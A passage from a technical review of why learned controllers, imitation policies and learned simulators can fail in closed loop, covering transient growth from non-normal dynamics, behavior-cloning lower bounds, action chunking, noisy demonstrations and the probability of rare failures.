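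A smooth policy could avoid the instability by responding to the second variable differently than the expert does, but this introduces an error of its own, which the term 1/(ML²) represents.

### How non-normality enters the proof

The copied loop in this proof is unstable, so its growth is not temporary. An eigenvalue test of its matrix would detect the instability. The theorem is therefore not evidence that temporary growth in stable loops causes failures.

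Non-normality matters to the proof for a different reason. System 1 is non-normal because it has a double eigenvalue of 0.75 but only one eigenvector direction, (1, −1). After k steps without control, its matrix is 0.75^k times the matrix with rows (1 + k, k) and (−k, 1 − k). The norm is 0.75^k × (k + √(k² + 1)), which peaks at a modest 2.60 at step 3, compared with 7.8 in the example loop.

The top-left entry of system 1 matters more here. On its own, the first variable would grow by 50 percent a step, but its coupling to the second variable keeps it stable. The demonstrations train the policy to cancel the second variable's effect on the first, which removes this stabilizing influence. A normal matrix cannot have a diagonal entry larger in size than its spectral radius, so in a stable normal system no variable depends on the others for its stability. If both systems were normal and stable,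 a policy that only canceled this effect would keep them stable.

Non-normality also brings system 1 closer to instability, as in the example loop. A change of norm 0.041 in its matrix can destabilize it, compared with 0.25 for a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues.

A short run may not show which side of the boundary a loop is on. The table shows the first variable of system 1 over time, starting from (1, 0), without control and with the copied policy that uses a = −0.3125.

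| Step | No control (stable) | Copied policy (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 31 |
| 50 | 0.00003 | 5,400 |

For the first three steps, the stable loop looks more dangerous. With μ = 1/8, the unstable loop overtakes the stable one only at step 10. Longer runs separate the two, because a deviation in a stable linear loop never exceeds C times its starting size. But in a real system, the deviation may reach a failure limit before the difference becomes visible, and a record that ends at the failure would fit either a stable or an unstable loop.

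### Better fit, worse performance

The two systems also show how execution can get worse as the fit improves. Suppose a policy for system 1 starts by doing nothing and gradually learns the expert's response to the second variable, but never learns a response to the first. When it has learned a fraction q of the expert's response to the second variable, the loop's larger eigenvalue is 0.75 + 0.75√q.

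| Share of the response learned | Action error at the demonstrated state (0, 1) | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/9 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 1/2 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 |

The loop reaches the edge of instability when only a ninth of the learning is done, and growth is fastest when the policy scores perfectly on the demonstrations. The square root in the formula comes from the double eigenvalue, as it did for small gain errors in the example loop.

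Simchowitz and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation. They used a four-variable version of their construction with system 1 and μ = 1/8, and trained neural networks on 8,192 demonstrations. They scored each execution of a policy by its largest deviation in the first variable, which the expert keeps at zero. During a single training run of behavior cloning, this deviation grew while the validation loss fell, so the policy with the lowest validation loss was one of the worst.

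Random actions that ignored the state caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and over longer runs random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which draw each action from a learned distribution, did better than plain behavior cloning. The simulation confirms that standard training methods can fail in this way, but the task was designed to make them fail, so the result does not show how often real systems would cause the same failure.

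A similar problem can arise when a program optimizes performance directly instead of copying an expert. In *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, Sznaier and Bozdag (2025) studied a one-variable system that grows by 10 percent a step without control. They searched for the controller that follows a reference signal most closely. Its tracking error was about 9 percent lower than that of the best safe controller, but it achieved this by exactly canceling the system's unstable behavior, so any disturbance of the action, however small, made the output grow without limit. The training loss did not reveal the problem because no such disturbance occurred in training. A small neural network optimized the same way had the same defect. As in the imitation proof, the growth is not temporary, because the loop is unstable.

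### When compounding becomes rare

Policies that are not simple can escape the lower bound, and some of them replace a common failure with a rare one. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with a one-variable system whose sign is unknown. For a growth factor of 1.1, it is

x(t+1) = ±1.1 x(t) + u(t)

A linear policy u = kx multiplies x by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1 at each step. These factors differ by 2.2, so the loop is unstable for at least one of the two signs. A policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x brings x to zero within two steps, and the deviation grows at most 2.2-fold before then. This policy is not simple because its action depends on the time as well as the state.

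A third policy chooses between the same two actions by a coin toss at every step. The right choice brings x to zero for good, and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.2. The average action is zero in every state and therefore smooth, but the size of the randomness depends on the state, so the policy is not simple. Starting from an error of 0.001, the deviation exceeds 1 only after nine wrong choices in a row, which happens in one run out of 512. A test of 100 runs would miss this failure about 82 percent of the time. If the starting error is a thousand times smaller, the failure takes 18 wrong choices in a row and occurs in one run out of about 262,000.

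This growth would eventually end with probability 1. It comes from an unlucky sequence of random actions, not from non-normality, which cannot occur in a system with one variable. Rare large excursions in a loop that normally returns to rest can therefore have a cause other than the one tested here.

For the full construction, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound that covers a broad class of random policies with smooth averages. The error still compounds exponentially, but only up to about ε^(1−q), for some q between 0 and 1. More data therefore reduces the error in execution more slowly than the error on the expert's data. The bound uses root-mean-square cost, which gives extra weight to rare, large errors. The compounding here can be confined to very low-probability events. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be substantially improved for this construction.

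If the system is unstable without control, no choice of policy helps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which every step multiplies a deviation and turns it in an unknown direction. The expert never leaves the path, so the recordings contain no information about these directions. When there are many variables, almost any action the policy could take is nearly perpendicular to the deviation and cannot cancel it. The error then grows at least as fast as 2^H, up to a fixed limit, for every learning program and every kind of policy.

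Better data can prevent exponential compounding. If the expert's loop is stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path, the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning grows only in proportion to H. The bound also contains the square of C/(1 − ρ), which is about 900 times larger for the example loop than for the uncoupled loop. Temporary growth can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably, even where the guarantee rules out exponential compounding. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing several actions at a time, or adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, can also prevent exponential compounding under suitable conditions.

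Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove another positive result for policies that choose from a finite list of rounded actions. Rounding makes exact matches possible again, but it adds an error that more data cannot remove. They prove that this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the expert's runs are stable and the action probabilities change gradually with the state. For deterministic policies, errors can still compound exponentially even when there is a limit on how sharply the action changes with the state. Cao and Xie also propose a method that adds a model of the system, which improves the bound and removes the requirement that action probabilities change gradually.

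### Gradient variance amplification

Before the 2025 theorem, an experimental study found that nearly identical policies can perform very differently. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of data, so every weight update contains some noise. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how this noise affects copied policies, mainly in a simulated two-legged walker. They made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, no randomness in the system or the expert, and a copy with the same type of network as the expert.

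The error on the expert's data fell smoothly, but the reward for a full run of the policy swung widely, even between one update and the next. Block and colleagues call this *gradient variance amplification*: training noise that is harmless in a single action becomes large when the policy runs in a loop. They tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Fresh demonstrations at every update did not stop the swings, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Using larger batches and shrinking the updates early both helped, but both slowed training. Averaging the weights over many updates worked best and had almost no disadvantages.

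These results are strong evidence that noise in the weights causes the swings, because several different methods of reducing the noise also reduced the swings. They are much weaker evidence about what happens inside the loop. Block and colleagues attribute the amplification to unstable closed-loop dynamics. In their linear example, a change to the policy with slope at most δ adds no more than about Hδ² to the error on the expert's data, but the loss of reward can grow exponentially with Hδ. Growth that stays exponential as the horizon lengthens indicates instability, because temporary growth in a stable linear loop is bounded regardless of the horizon.

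The swings in reward may have more than one cause in the walker. The walker's dynamics become abruptly nonlinear when its feet strike the ground, and a policy that is close to overbalancing can lose most of its reward after a tiny change in its weights. Chaos is also a plausible cause, since Young and Pugeault found positive Lyapunov exponents for trained policies. Block and colleagues did not compute peak gains, so we can't tell from their experiments how much temporary growth contributed. The swings were milder in some other simulated bodies, including a humanoid with many more variables than the walker, so having more variables did not by itself make the problem worse.

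## Computer experiments on trained controllers and simulators

Unlike Block and colleagues, Wu computed peak gains, first for artificial linear loops and then for a simulated drone. Wu separates two influences on how widely a loop's state scatters: the *source*, which is noise in the control action, and the *amplifier*, which is the closed-loop matrix A. If independent noise with covariance W enters at every step through a matrix G, the covariance of the state settles at

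Σ = GWGᵀ + A(GWGᵀ)Aᵀ + A²(GWGᵀ)(A²)ᵀ + …

Each term is the scatter left by noise that entered a given number of steps earlier. The peak gain also depends on the powers of A, so a non-normal A can increase both the scatter and the peak gain.

### Same eigenvalues, different geometry

In the first experiment, Wu built 21 loops with the same noise and the same eigenvalues, giving a spectral radius of 0.93. Only the angles between the eigenvectors differed. Wu measured non-normality by the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and rises as they get closer to parallel. Across the 21 loops, its correlation was 0.996 with the peak gain and 0.970 with the total variance of the state.

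An eigenvalue test would give all 21 loops the same score, so the experiment shows clearly that geometry alone can increase scatter. But it includes no trained policy, and the outcome follows from the formula above. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise steadily with the same parameter will correlate strongly.

### Smoothing the noise

In the second experiment, Wu kept one strongly non-normal matrix fixed and compared independent noise with a smoothed version over 512 runs of 80 steps.

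| Quantity | Independent noise | Smoothed noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the input | 0.0399 | 0.00317 | −92% |
| Total variance of the state | 15.85 | 12.39 | −21.8% |
| Average peak length of the state | 7.42 | 5.56 | −25% |
| Peak gain of the loop | 5.55 | 5.55 | none |

The printed smoothing formula does not match these figures. It sets each new input to (1 − β) times the previous input plus β times the raw one, with β = 0.85. This multiplies the variance of independent noise by β/(2 − β), or 0.74, a reduction of 26 percent. If 0.85 is instead the weight on the previous input, the factor is 0.15/1.85, or 0.081, which matches the reported reduction of 92 percent. Wu's simulations therefore probably smoothed much more heavily than the formula indicates, and anyone repeating them with the printed formula would get a weaker effect.

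The state variance fell far less than the input variance because smoothing removes fast jitter but leaves slow drift, which a slowly decaying loop accumulates. This happens even without non-normality: in a one-variable loop that multiplies its state by 0.93 at each step, the heavier smoothing cuts the state variance by only 31 percent. Non-normality widens the gap. If noise enters the second variable, the same smoothing cuts that variable's variance by 39 percent in the uncoupled loop, but cuts the first variable's variance by only 16 percent in the example loop. The coupling adds up the second variable over many steps, so slow drift matters even more.

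Wu concludes that smoothing can reduce the scatter without changing the peak gain. This holds by construction in the experiment, because the matrix stays fixed and only the noise passes through the filter. On a real controller, the filter also acts on the controller's corrections and delays them. If the controller's whole command passes through the filter in the example loop, with a weight of 0.85 on the previous input, the first variable peaks at 14.6 instead of 7.75 after the disturbance (0, 1). With the weights as printed, it peaks at 7.9. Heavy smoothing could therefore reduce ordinary scatter and still bring the loop closer to a failure limit after a sudden push.

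### The simulated drone

Wu then simulated a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, in four scenarios and with four levels of disturbance. For each scenario and level, three random seeds gave 48 runs each. At the highest level, the results were:

| Scenario | Peak gain | Cut in action variance | Cut in state variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hover | 9.84 | 90% | 53% |
| Heavy payload | 9.65 | 87% | 26% |
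| Agile pitch | 10.13 | 89% | 48% |
| Payload differs from the model | 7.51 | 85% | 23% |

The drone simulation's peak gain of 7.5 to 10 is similar to that of the example loop, which supports the idea that a realistic controlled system can be quite strongly non-normal. The figure comes from a local linear approximation and the unscaled state, so by itself it is a poor measure of the distance to a crash. It also doesn't predict how much smoothing helps. Normal hover and heavy payload have almost the same peak gain, but smoothing cut state variance twice as much in normal hover.

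The average reduction in state variance across the scenarios was 4 percent at the lowest nonzero disturbance level, 15 percent at the middle level and 37 percent at the highest. In a linear loop driven only by noise, the percentage would be the same at every level. Something other than the added noise must therefore have caused much of the variance at the lower levels, perhaps the drone's recovery from its starting position.

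Wu did not vary the drone's eigenvectors while holding its eigenvalues fixed, and presents the simulation as consistent with the mechanism rather than proof of it. Wu also does not say how the drone's controller was trained. Most importantly for rare failures, Wu measured variance and did not count crashes. Even a count might have found no crashes, because a failure with a probability of one in a thousand per run has a 56 percent chance of never occurring in the 576 runs at each disturbance level.

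### Kreiss constants for a policy's actions

Engineers rarely know the matrix of a learned loop. Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, avoid this problem by analyzing how a policy's actions change from step to step, rather than how the physical state changes. They build the policy so that it produces a matrix at every step:

1. A network called an encoder turns the previous action into a longer list of numbers, z.
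2. The policy network reads the physical state and outputs a matrix B.
3. The list z becomes (I + B)z.
4. A second network, the decoder, turns the new list into the next action.

This structure reduces performance only slightly. With four numbers in z, the average reward on a lunar-landing task was 268, compared with 225 to 273 for five standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

After training, Li and Maulik can choose any physical state, read off B and compute the spectral radius of I + B. If the radius is below 1 but I + B is non-normal, they also estimate the Kreiss constant by evaluating the resolvent at many complex numbers outside the unit circle. A large constant means that the actions could grow before they settle.

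They tried this on a pendulum that the policy had to swing up and balance. Under standard conditions, the policy succeeded and the Kreiss constant stayed small. When they raised gravity from 10 to 15 and the mass from 1.0 to 1.1, the pendulum kept swinging without ever reaching the top, and the Kreiss constant spiked at regular intervals.

The spikes accompanied the failure, but they are weak evidence that temporary growth caused it, because gravity's pull on the pendulum had become 65 percent stronger, which could make the policy fail without any amplification. Li and Maulik also used Floquet analysis, which multiplies the matrices over a full cycle of the motion, and found a growth exponent of 0.96, or 2.6-fold growth per step. The action dynamics were therefore unstable over the cycle, not just temporarily amplifying. The actions stayed bounded because the simulator clips them and the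 encoder starts again from the clipped action.

Eigenvalues gave the best warning of a crash. In a modified landing task, the policy had to hover, and it crashed in one of the four cases shown. The spectral radius of the action dynamics rose several steps before the motion looked abnormal. This is promising for monitoring, but such an alarm responds to local instability and would not be triggered by temporary growth in a stable loop.

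The Kreiss constants are only rough local indicators. Each one describes what would happen if B stayed fixed at its value for a single state, but B changes with the state. Li and Maulik acknowledge that a guarantee would require the joint spectral radius, which they call generally infeasible to compute here. B also leaves out the physical system, so a policy's actions can be steady but wrong. The meaning of an alarm also depends on the task. A walking robot, for example, passes through unstable phases in every stride. Li and Maulik leave false-alarm rates and warning times to future work.

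The printed formula for the Kreiss constant divides |ζ| − 1 by the norm of the resolvent, whereas the standard definition multiplies them. Taken literally, this gives infinity for every matrix, because the resolvent shrinks toward zero as |ζ| grows. The formula also uses B instead of I + B, the matrix that updates z. If I + B were the matrix of the example loop, its peak gain would be 7.8, while that of B would be only 2.0. The software may use the correct definition, but it is safer to compare the plotted values with one another than to treat them as bounds on growth.

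### Learned simulators

Temporary growth could also affect a *learned simulator*, a network that predicts how a physical system evolves. In a long forecast, the simulator takes each prediction as its next input, so its errors feed back into later predictions even though there is no controller. A small error, like a small deviation from a policy's path, is multiplied by a new matrix at each step. For the simulator, this matrix is the *Jacobian* J(t), which contains the network's derivatives at the current state.

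Pervez and Locatello argue that non-normal Jacobians cause much of the error in long forecasts, especially when the Jacobians at different steps do not *commute*, meaning that the order in which they act matters. The example matrix and its transpose do not commute, and alternating them produces unlimited growth. Pervez and Locatello therefore add two penalties to the usual training loss. For a random vector v, the penalties are

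‖(JᵀJ − JJᵀ)v‖² and ‖(J(t+1)J(t) − J(t)J(t+1))v‖²

The first penalty is zero for every v only if J is normal, and the second only if the two Jacobians commute. The program can compute the products they require without storing J, which has 16,384 rows in one of the models. The penalties apply to an internal layer of the network rather than to the predicted state. They lengthen training by about 20 to 30 percent but do not slow the finished simulator.

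The paper's theorem gives this method little support because it assumes that every Jacobian has a norm of at most some α below 1. Every step then shrinks every error, so temporary growth in that norm is impossible, and after T steps an error is at most α^T times its original size. The appendix claims that the norm of a product of T such matrices can still be much larger than α^T, but this contradicts a basic inequality that the paper uses.

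The assumption is also unrealistic for some of the systems in the experiments. An accurate simulator of a chaotic flow has to magnify small errors, because the real flow does. The theory doesn't explain the need for the second penalty either. If every Jacobian is exactly normal and stable, its norm equals its spectral radius, so the product shrinks whether or not the matrices commute. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

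### Waves, oceans and weather

The cleanest test uses the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves that travel without losing their shape. Its solutions are not chaotic, so chaos in the true system cannot explain a bad forecast. Pervez and Locatello trained the simulators on single waves for 200 steps and tested them on up to three interacting waves for 5,000 steps. They also compared the simulators with PDE-Refiner, which repeatedly corrects each prediction and takes five times as long to run. The table gives the normalized squared error.

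| Step | No penalties | PDE-Refiner | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.061 |

At step 50, the simulator with penalties was 80 times worse than the one without, but by step 5,000 it was about 30 times better. A second type of network showed the same reversal on single waves. With penalties, its one-step error was about four times as large, but its error at step 200 was about 1/200 as large. As in behavior cloning, single-step accuracy was a poor guide to performance in a loop.

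The penalties also greatly reduced the simulator's error in a chaotic two-dimensional flow. The variables are scaled so that an error of 1 is as large as the typical variation of the flow. Without penalties, the error passed 1 at about step 33 and reached 6.0 at step 199, compared with 0.67 with penalties. Part of this advantage came from a smaller initial error, which was 0.0028 after one step with penalties and 0.0040 without. But by step 20, the error had grown 18-fold with penalties and 68-fold without, which the initial difference does not explain.

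For sea surface temperature, the simulator learned from 1,200 weeks of observations and then forecast 376 weeks without correction. The penalties reduced the average error by a factor of three. This comparison uses a single starting date, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

The weather experiment is the most realistic. Pervez and Locatello took FourCastNet, a global weather model with about 74 million parameters, and trained it further on three years of its original training data. They tested ten-day forecasts from 41 starting dates in each of two later years. The table shows the error, in degrees Celsius, in air temperature two meters above the ground.

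| Test | Original model | Further training | Further training with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, day 5 | 2.03 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| 2018, day 8 | 3.00 | 3.97 | 2.87 |
| 2018, day 9 | 4.32 | 7.62 | 3.19 |
| 2018, day 10 | 7.53 | 16.16 | 4.48 |
| 2019, day 10 | 5.54 | 14.43 | 3.99 |

The gain is large for this variable but almost absent for others. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the penalized model was slightly worse than the original on day 10 in both years. The penalties mainly helped where the original forecast's error was growing rapidly. With ordinary further training, the temperature error roughly doubled each day at the end of the forecast. This could be temporary growth or true instability, and a ten-day forecast is too short to tell which.

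These results are good evidence that the penalties improve long forecasts, but they do not show that the penalties do so by reducing temporary growth. Pervez and Locatello measured forecast errors, not the amplification produced by the Jacobians. Halving every Jacobian would divide both penalties by 16 but leave the matrices just as non-normal relative to their size, so the network may have become less sensitive in general. Pervez and Locatello cite an earlier method that limits the size of the Jacobians directly. Comparing the two methods at equal Jacobian size would help to settle the question.

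### Executing actions in blocks

Two common practices in robot learning limit compounding error in a way that experiments can test more directly. One is *action chunking*, in which a policy plans a block of several actions from one observation of the state and executes them all before observing it again. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents exponential compounding if the system is stable without control, the policy would stabilize its own internal model of the system, and the blocks are long enough. The internal model does not have to be accurate, and the required block length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants.

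The two systems from the imitation lower bound, whose demonstrations are identical, show how this works. Suppose the true system is system 2, but the copy has learned the expert's response for system 1. Its first action would bring system 1 to rest, so it plans zero actions for the rest of the block. In system 2, that first action instead magnifies the deviation (1, 0) to a length of 2.49 after one step and 2.64 after two. The deviation then shrinks by 12.5 percent a step, with the copy doing nothing, until the next block begins.

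| Actions per block | Change in the first variable over one block |
|---|---|
| 1 | grows 2.4-fold |
| 5 | grows 1.8-fold |
| 10 | shrinks to 0.91 |
| 20 | shrinks to 0.24 |

With blocks of ten or more, the natural decay outweighs the copy's mistake, and the unstable loop becomes stable. In this example, action chunking remedies the compounding error, but the deviation still grows 2.64-fold before it decays. An eigenvalue test of the block-to-block motion would miss this temporary growth.

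Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a six-variable version of the imitation problem. The copies learned from 100 demonstrations and executed between 1 and 16 actions at a time. All of them had a training error of at most one in a million. The copies that responded at every step still had exponentially compounding errors, but executing actions in longer blocks reduced them.

Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Each setting was tested with three trained models and 50 runs per model. Executing slightly longer blocks of actions greatly raised the success rate, while predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Very long blocks reduced success, as one would expect when the arm moves without feedback for the length of a block. At 20 actions per second, a block of 32 lasts about a second and a half.

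This test counted successes and failures, unlike the experiments by Wu and by Pervez and Locatello. But the failures were common, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether temporary growth caused them. A fast low-level controller also gave the arm a built-in advantage by tracking the policy's position commands, which made the system stable between observations.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, has no such controller in their experiments, and simple action chunking was disastrous there. An unstable body needs continual correction, and acting without new observations lets errors grow. Like any delay in feedback, a longer block therefore protects against a policy's wrong responses but leaves the system exposed to disturbances that arrive during the block.

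### Noise in the demonstrations

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. In some of them, they add random noise to the executed action but record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back.

The noise provides the most information where it is most needed, because an action error enters the system through the same channel as the noise and the loop magnifies both in the same directions. Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters the second variable of the example loop at every step. The standard deviation is then about 0.023 for the second variable and about 0.32 for the first. The recordings therefore contain plenty of information about the expert's response to the first variable, where a gain error of only 0.005 can destabilize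 the loop. Without noise, recordings of an expert that has brought the system to rest contain no information about that response.

Zhang and colleagues describe this effect near a general path with the *controllability Gramian*, the state covariance that unit noise in the actions would produce at each step of the linearized loop. Errors grow most in the directions with large eigenvalues. The copy has to match the expert's responses closely in those directions, but it can ignore directions that the noise barely reaches, because its own errors barely reach them either. In the resulting bound, the execution error, measured as the total squared deviation from the expert, is at most a constant times the horizon times the squared error on the mixed demonstrations.

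The mixture matters because noisy recordings alone can leave out the expert's undisturbed path. When the action has many components, random noise is almost never close to zero in all of them at once, so a copy can match every noisy recording and still be wrong on the undisturbed path. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this error persists however well the copy fits the noisy data, although a single clean demonstration is enough to reveal it.

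The experiments tested noise on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot, with runs of 300 steps. For each setting, five copies were trained and evaluated on 100 runs. On HalfCheetah, enough noise improved the reward substantially and matched DAgger and DART, which are more elaborate methods that collect new demonstrations in several rounds as the copy improves. On Humanoid, simple noise worked reliably, while the elaborate methods sometimes did worse.

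Larger noise worked better, up to a limit. This agrees with the new theory, whereas a simpler analysis would imply using very little noise for an accurate copy. On HalfCheetah, the largest setting changed each of the six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that setting, recording the noisy action instead of the intended one was catastrophic, because the copy learned the noise as well. On Humanoid, the largest noise was chosen so that the expert completed about 80 percent of the possible steps, so some demonstrations ended in a fall, which would be expensive with a real robot.

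These experiments support the claim that a copy must be trained on examples of recovery to behave well in a loop. They are less informative about temporary growth, because the noise also trains the copy to avoid instability, and reducing either one can improve reward. Comparing the copies' eigenvalues and peak gains before and after training with noise would show which effect is larger.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

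Another approach is to search only among controllers that cannot make the loop unstable. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a base controller that already stabilizes the system and an observer that predicts each measurement. They call the difference between the measurement and the prediction a surprise, and feed it to a neural network whose output is added to the base controller's action. The network is a *recurrent equilibrium network*, or REN, a type that is stable for every setting of its weights. The combination is called a Youla-REN, after a classical way of describing all the controllers that stabilize a linear system.

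Under the conditions of their theorems, the whole loop stays stable during training, whatever the reward and however short the training runs. Ordinary policies lack this guarantee, so their fit can improve while the loop becomes unstable. The loop is also *contracting*, which is a stronger property than returning to one operating point. It means that any two runs with the same inputs satisfy the bound in the definition of (C, ρ) stability, so the distance between them eventually decays toward zero, which rules out chaos as well as instability.

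But the guarantee does not limit the peak, because the definition puts no upper limit on the constant C. The example loop is contracting. For linear systems, the classical description covers every stabilizing controller, including the fast cart controller whose speed peaks at 37. A training program that searches this family for a quick return to rest could select that controller without violating the guarantee.

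Barbara and colleagues also consider a stronger property that could provide a limit. A loop has a *Lipschitz bound* γ if the squared difference between any two runs, summed over time, is at most γ² times the summed squared difference between their disturbances, plus a term for different starting states. If two runs start in the same state and one receives a single push of size 1, their states can never differ by more than γ afterwards, so an engineer who knows γ has a guaranteed limit on the peak.

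The limit can be very loose, because γ must also cover disturbances that push in the worst direction for a long time. For the example loop, γ is about 200, while the peak gain is 7.8. The guarantee can also weaken when the system is nonlinear, the sensors measure only part of its state, and unknown disturbances act on it. The loop may then no longer be contracting, but Barbara and colleagues prove that its response to known inputs is still contracting and its response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

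A controller that is stable by construction can also be trained for a low peak, since the training program can minimize any objective within the stable family. An engineer could penalize the largest excursion, after the disturbances that matter, of a quantity with a failure limit. The stability guarantee would still hold, and the penalty would discourage large peaks, at least for the disturbances that appear in training.

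## Probability theory: how ordinary noise produces rare failures

Gusts, sensor errors and rounding disturb a real controller at every step. Each disturbance may be tiny, but a loop with strong transient amplification magnifies their effects, and many of these add up. If the disturbances are random, probability theory gives the chance that their combined effect exceeds a failure limit.

### How far noise spreads the state

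Suppose again that independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters the second variable of the example loop at every step. Wu measured the resulting kind of scatter in simulations, but for a known matrix we can calculate it. Let S₁₁ and S₂₂ be the variances of the two variables and S₁₂ their covariance, the average of their product. After a long time these numbers stop changing, so each must equal its own value one step later:

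S₂₂ = 0.81 S₂₂ + 0.0001

S₁₂ = 0.81 S₁₂ + 1.8 S₂₂

S₁₁ = 0.81 S₁₁ + 3.6 S₁₂ + 4 S₂₂

Solving from the top down gives S₂₂ = 0.00053, S₁₂ = 0.0050 and S₁₁ = 0.106, so the first variable has a standard deviation of 0.325. An uncoupled variable with the same noise would have a standard deviation of 0.023, about a fourteenth as much.

About 90 percent of the first variable's variance comes from the term 3.6 S₁₂. The second variable tends to stay on one side of zero for several steps, and during that time the first variable keeps moving in the same direction.

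The same result follows from the loop's response to a single disturbance. A disturbance of size 1 in the second variable changes the first variable by 2k × 0.9^(k−1) after k steps. The squares of these changes sum to 1,055.5, whose square root is 32.5, so the loop turns noise of 0.01 into scatter of 0.325. The factor of 32.5 is about four times the peak gain of 7.8, because new noise arrives while the effects of earlier noise persist. A loop's scatter therefore depends on both the peak and the duration of the amplification.

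### From scatter to failure

Suppose the loop fails when its first variable goes above 1.3 or below −1.3. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve, the first variable is Gaussian too. Each limit is 4.0 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of being beyond either one at a given step is about 0.000063. In the uncoupled loop, the limits are 57 standard deviations from the mean and the chance is about 10⁻⁶⁹⁹, so failure would never happen in practice.

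The failure probability changes very steeply with the amplification. Changing the coupling of 2 in the example matrix scales the scatter in proportion but leaves both eigenvalues at 0.9:

| Coupling | Standard deviation of the first variable | Distance to the limit, in standard deviations | Chance of being beyond the limit at a given step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 8.0 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1.8 | 0.292 | 4.4 | 0.0000088 |
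| 2 | 0.325 | 4.0 | 0.000063 |
| 2.2 | 0.357 | 3.6 | 0.00028 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 2.0 | 0.045 |

Ten percent more amplification makes failure about four times as likely, and doubling the amplification makes it about 700 times as likely. A change in the noise level has the same effect as an equal change in the coupling. Failures are rare only within a fairly narrow range of amplification. Below that range they practically never happen, and above it they would show up in a few short trials.

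The chance that a whole run fails differs from the chance that a single step exceeds the limit. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, define failure as a quantity exceeding its threshold at any time during an interval. Engineers call finding the probability of this the first-passage problem, and Beck and Zuev note that it has no analytical solution even for a simple linear oscillator driven by Gaussian noise. Adding up the probabilities for all steps overstates the risk, because steps beyond the limit come in groups. In the example loop, successive values of the first variable have a correlation of 0.994, and an excursion beyond the limit lasts between five and six steps on average. A new excursion begins about once in 90,000 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps fails about 1 percent of the time, whereas adding up the step probabilities would give 6 percent.

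Failures are rare in this loop, but about 1,200 steps of ordinary operation are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the scatter that causes them to within roughly 10 percent. If the loop is linear and the noise Gaussian, this estimate gives the failure probability to within a factor of about seven, usually before any failure has occurred. This weakens the claim that ordinary trials miss such failures, since a tester would miss them only by counting failures without measuring the scatter.

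### The most likely route to failure

Many different sequences of disturbances can carry the first variable to 1.3. For Gaussian noise, the probability of a sequence falls as the sum of its squared disturbances rises, so the most likely route is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Let w(k) be the disturbance that enters k steps before the failure, and h(k) = 2k × 0.9^(k−1) its effect on the first variable at the moment of failure. The task is to minimize

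w(1)² + w(2)² + w(3)² + …

subject to the condition

h(1)w(1) + h(2)w(2) + h(3)w(3) + … = 1.3

The solution makes each disturbance proportional to its effect, h(k), so w(k) = 1.3 h(k)/1,055.5. Disturbances with larger effects contribute more, but each contribution is small because the total is spread over many steps.

| Steps before failure | Disturbance | Second variable | First variable |
|---|---|---|---|
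| 40 | 0.0016 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.0035 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.0067 | 0.042 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.0095 | 0.072 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.0081 | 0.079 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.061 | 1.30 |

The largest disturbance, about 0.0095, comes nine or ten steps before the failure and is smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. In a real failure, ordinary noise is added to this route, so the individual disturbances look much like those at any other time. The failure comes from an unlucky run of ordinary disturbances that mostly push the same way.

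A single disturbance could also cause a failure, but its effect peaks at 7.75 times its size, so it would have to be at least 0.168, or nearly 17 standard deviations. The chance of a disturbance that large at any one step is less than 10⁻⁶².

Adding up the disturbances still reveals the run. Along the most likely route, the last 20 disturbances sum to 0.156, which is 3.5 standard deviations for a sum of 20. The second variable is itself a similar running total, and five steps before the failure it is 3.4 of its own standard deviations from zero. The failure is not yet certain at that point, because without further disturbances the first variable would peak at 1.24 and return. A monitor that tracked both variables could therefore give a controller a few steps to act.

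### Large-deviation theory

This calculation is a simple case of *large-deviation theory*, the mathematics of very improbable outcomes. The theory assigns each path a cost, called its action, which measures how much the noise must do to produce it. As the noise becomes weaker, the probability of an event comes to depend mainly on its cheapest path:

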